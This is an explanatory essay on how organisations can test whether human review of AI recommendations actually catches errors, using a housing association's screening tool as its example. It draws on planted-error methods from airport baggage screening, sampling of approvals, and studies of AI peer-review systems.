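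In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to document a test plan with the sampling method and size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. For automated recruitment, it expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Monthly figures for small groups will fluctuate widely. If ten voucher holders apply in a month, one mistake changes their error rate by ten percentage points.

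Past tenants are also an incomplete sample, because the association has no rent records for people it refused. If officers used to accept only voucher holders with excellent references, those tenants' good payment records are little evidence of how voucher holders without such references would pay. The association could find out by letting flats to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool would refuse, and accepting that some would fall into arrears. Even a good result would not show that the tool is right about a particular applicant, because a tool that is right about 97% of voucher holders can still have attached a stranger's eviction to that applicant's file.

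### Records that let someone repeat the work

To repeat a decision, another person needs the model's version, the inputs, the prompt if there was one, and the source documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to its effect. If the association's log had included the court's case number for the eviction, the second officer could have looked up the case in a few minutes.

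Recording the version of an AI model can be difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested several AI systems on psychology papers and found that some model names were undated aliases, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. Two commercial review tools showed no version at all, so Litvak recorded the date of each run instead. If an association records only a product's name, a year later it may be unable to run the model that produced the score. It could ask the vendor for a fixed version, and it should save the full output either way.

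The version of a document that gets used may also differ from the one a reviewer approved. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. If his approval had been tied to one exact version of the file, the software could have blocked the uncorrected draft.

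A record of the tool's work doesn't show what the person considered. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. The comment proposes records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker looked at. It also distinguishes the factors that produced an output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. These differed in the refused housing application.

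Storage is cheap, but keeping complete files on people the association has refused creates a privacy risk, so the association needs to set a date for deleting them. Anyone who reruns the tool on the same records will get 38 again. This shows that the record is complete and gives a critic something to examine, but it also repeats the original mistake.

### A second analysis without the output

The association could give a second officer a sample of applications without the score, the rationale or Keller's decision, so that none of these can influence the second judgment. Reviewing 100 files a year would take 50 hours at half an hour each.

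When the two officers disagree, someone still has to find out who was right. They can also agree and both be wrong, since a second officer whose file contained the stranger's eviction would probably refuse the applicant too. The second analysis should therefore start from primary documents, such as the court's own record, rather than the screening company's summary.

People also disagree when no AI is involved, which limits what this method can measure. If two careful officers reach the same result on only 85% of files, a tool that agrees with one of them on 85% is doing about as well as this method can show.

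A second AI model is much cheaper than a second officer. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers and counted how many each system found. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, because some found errors that others missed. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the individual scores are probably out of date.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Several models can therefore all pass a flawed analysis because none of them detects what is missing. A rationale that leaves out a housing voucher has the same kind of fault.

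### Fake threats in airport luggage

Besides testing the tool or the decision, an organisation can test its reviewers by giving them cases that contain known errors and counting how many they catch. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors. Programmers use the same principle to judge their tests. *Open-source Defect Injection Benchmark Testbed for the Evaluation of Testing* (2020) describes software that inserts defects into a working program and logs whether each test activated them. A similar log for human reviewers could show which of them never opened the relevant document and which read it but missed the error.

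Airports have the most experience with this. In a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. At many European airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must get more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

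Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned for the US aviation regulator to compare screeners' performance on fake and real threats. The best field evidence on whether scores on fake threats reflect detection of real ones came 25 years later. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

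Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item in a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items on average, a smaller share than of the fake ones. Scores on the fake threats were therefore useful for ranking screeners but overstated how well all of them detected real items. The 79% also depends on how hard the testers made the items to find, so it isn't a true detection rate.

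Judging how well an individual performs takes many cases. Airport screeners each needed about 100 fake threats before their scores separated strong from weak performers with the minimum reliability researchers usually accept. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, reaching the recommended standard of reliability took 214 fake threats on average. The airport's data also left out false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which screeners reject for good reasons, such as oversized liquids.

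### Planting errors in the review queue

Suppose a group of landlords receives 10,000 recommended refusals a year. Over four months, it plants 100 wrong ones among them, about 3% of the files its officers see in that time. Some include another person's eviction, some omit a voucher, and some give the wrong income. The officers catch 40 of the 100.

The estimated detection rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, on either side of the estimate, from roughly 30% to 50%. If the landlords repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. If the tool makes 400 wrong recommendations a year, the officers probably miss between 200 and 280 of them. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many planted cases.

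That interval is for the whole team. If five officers each saw 20 planted files and Keller caught 8, Keller's own rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The interval is also valid only if each planted case is a separate test of the same ability. If the officers caught all 40 files with a wrong income but none of the 60 with a missing voucher, the overall rate of 40% would not describe how well they catch either kind of error. The landlords should report the result for each kind separately.

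The landlords also need test files with recommendations that someone has already confirmed are correct, because the planted errors don't show how often officers reverse correct recommendations. Suppose officers wrongly reverse 8 of 400 such files. The estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 4%. That range includes the earlier break-even point of one in 60, or about 1.7%, so even after 500 test files the landlords couldn't be sure whether their officers were removing more errors than they added.

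Planted cases can also show when review gets worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' detection of fake threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. The landlords could compare detection rates for planted cases early and late in the day.

The ICO lists a version of this test, "mystery shopping", among its options for checking human reviewers of AI decisions. An organisation gives its reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Any such test needs a safeguard like the airports' second look at the bag, so that no real applicant receives a planted refusal.

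Reviewers may recognise the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake threat images. About a third of the images contained a visual fault or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag, so placing the fake threats carefully would avoid much of it.

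The scores still predicted covert test results at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, so a test can be useful even if people recognize some of the fakes. Landlords could make their tests more realistic by reusing errors that officers or applicants had already found, with the names changed. The resulting detection rate would probably still be too high, especially if the tool's real errors tend to occur in difficult cases. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat, which is one reason airports still need covert tests.

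### Checking approvals as well as overrides

When reviewers miss an error, they approve the decision, so someone who reads only the log of overrides will never find the errors they missed. The ICO's audit guidance asks for such a log, with reasons, and managers naturally look at overrides first because there are few of them and each one records a disagreement.

The officers in the earlier example caught 160 of the tool's 400 errors and wrongly reversed 96 correct recommendations. Checking all 256 overrides would reveal those 96 mistakes but not the 240 errors the officers missed, which are among the 9,744 approvals. If someone rechecked 300 randomly chosen approvals and found 7 wrong, the best estimate would be about 227 missed errors among all the approvals, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 500.

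The two checks together give a detection rate for real errors. The officers caught 160 and missed an estimated 227, so they detected about 41%. This estimate is much less precise than the one from planted cases, since the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%, but it doesn't rely on invented errors. It also takes longer to produce. At 20 minutes per file, rechecking the 300 approvals takes 100 hours.

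The sample has to be random, or at least chosen by a known rule. An auditor could examine more approvals of the kinds most likely to be wrong, such as low scores for voucher holders, and give those cases less weight in the estimate. If officers choose which files to submit, they will tend to pick their best work, and the sample won't represent the rest.

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates Britain's recent reform, asks organisations to analyse why and how often reviewers accept an AI output, and why they reject one. It also advises training reviewers to explain both kinds of decision. A reason for each approval would help an auditor, but a reviewer with a heavy caseload would soon start pasting in the same sentence.

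Rechecking a sample thoroughly is probably more useful than checking everything quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points or focus on borderline cases.

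### Proofs and judgments

In some work, a computer can check the whole analysis. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released AI-written mathematical proofs along with versions in a language called Lean. A program checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, or the attention of whoever read it, because anyone with the file can rerun the checker. A mathematician's signature would add nothing to the result. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the conjecture mathematicians care about, because the checker would also accept a correct proof of a different statement. The housing tool's income test had a similar problem, since its arithmetic was correct but it used the wrong rent.

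Most decisions about people mix questions that a computer or a clerk could settle with others that nobody can.

| Question about the refusal | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the income 1.25 times the full rent? | Arithmetic |
| Whose eviction is it? | The court's record |
| Do voucher holders with low scores fall behind on rent? | Past tenants' payments, after a year or more |
| How much risk of arrears justifies refusing someone a home? | No test; someone with authority has to decide |

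An association can check the first two without waiting a year for outcomes, and the second check would have exposed the misattributed eviction.

Sometimes a decision can't be checked against an outcome because the outcome never happens. In 2020 England cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than predicted. Nobody can know how many of those lower grades were wrong, because teachers' predictions can be too generous and the students never sat the exams. Outsiders could still have examined the method in advance. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

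Evidence can't settle the last question in the table. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. An organisation can still write down its chosen standard and test whether the tool and the officers apply it consistently. Applicants can then dispute the standard itself.

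### Can validation become a formality too?

The ICO wants organisations to name the people responsible for testing a system and for its final validation, but those people can sign a report as carelessly as Keller signed the refusal. Langer and colleagues see the same risk in the AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the overseer "has been made aware" of automation bias even if the employer had only sent one email about it. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

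Their alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and correct them accurately. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* similarly calls for testing people's ability to oversee each high-risk application. This is harder to fake, but an organisation can still make the test too easy. Litvak did this by accident with a first set of planted errors so basic that the models caught almost all of them, and it took several attempts to produce a set that separated good systems from weak ones.

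The association could make the test harder to rig by fixing the pass mark in advance, letting someone outside the lettings team choose the planted errors, and giving the raw results to its auditor. If officers catch 98% of the errors, the auditor should check whether the errors were too easy to spot. These precautions don't guarantee an honest test, and there is no agreed pass mark for human oversight. But the test can show that officers are missing errors, whereas a log of approvals looks the same whether they catch 10% or 90%.

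### What a small organisation can afford

Full empirical testing requires people who know how to design studies, and Langer and colleagues note that it's unclear how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but a checklist based on paperwork could miss problems when the paperwork looks good.

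AI has made parts of the work much cheaper. Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents per paper, or 4 cents for each planted error it caught, while one commercial tool cost about $50 per paper. But the best system produced 512 comments on the ten papers to find 71 planted errors, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right. At two minutes per comment, a person would need 17 hours to assess them all, which would cost far more than the $3 spent on running the model.

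Small landlords could also share the expense. Several associations that use the same tool could pool their past cases, commission one validation and exchange planted files. Each would still need to check how the tool performs on its own applicants, because a tool that works for most of the group may fail in a town where many tenants have vouchers.

Even a very small check can be informative. If an association compares 30 random refusals with the court records and voucher letters and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, but the check would have ruled out a tool that gets a quarter of its refusals wrong. At 20 minutes per file, this would take ten hours a year, and an association that can't spare that time has little basis for refusing anyone a home on the tool's recommendation.
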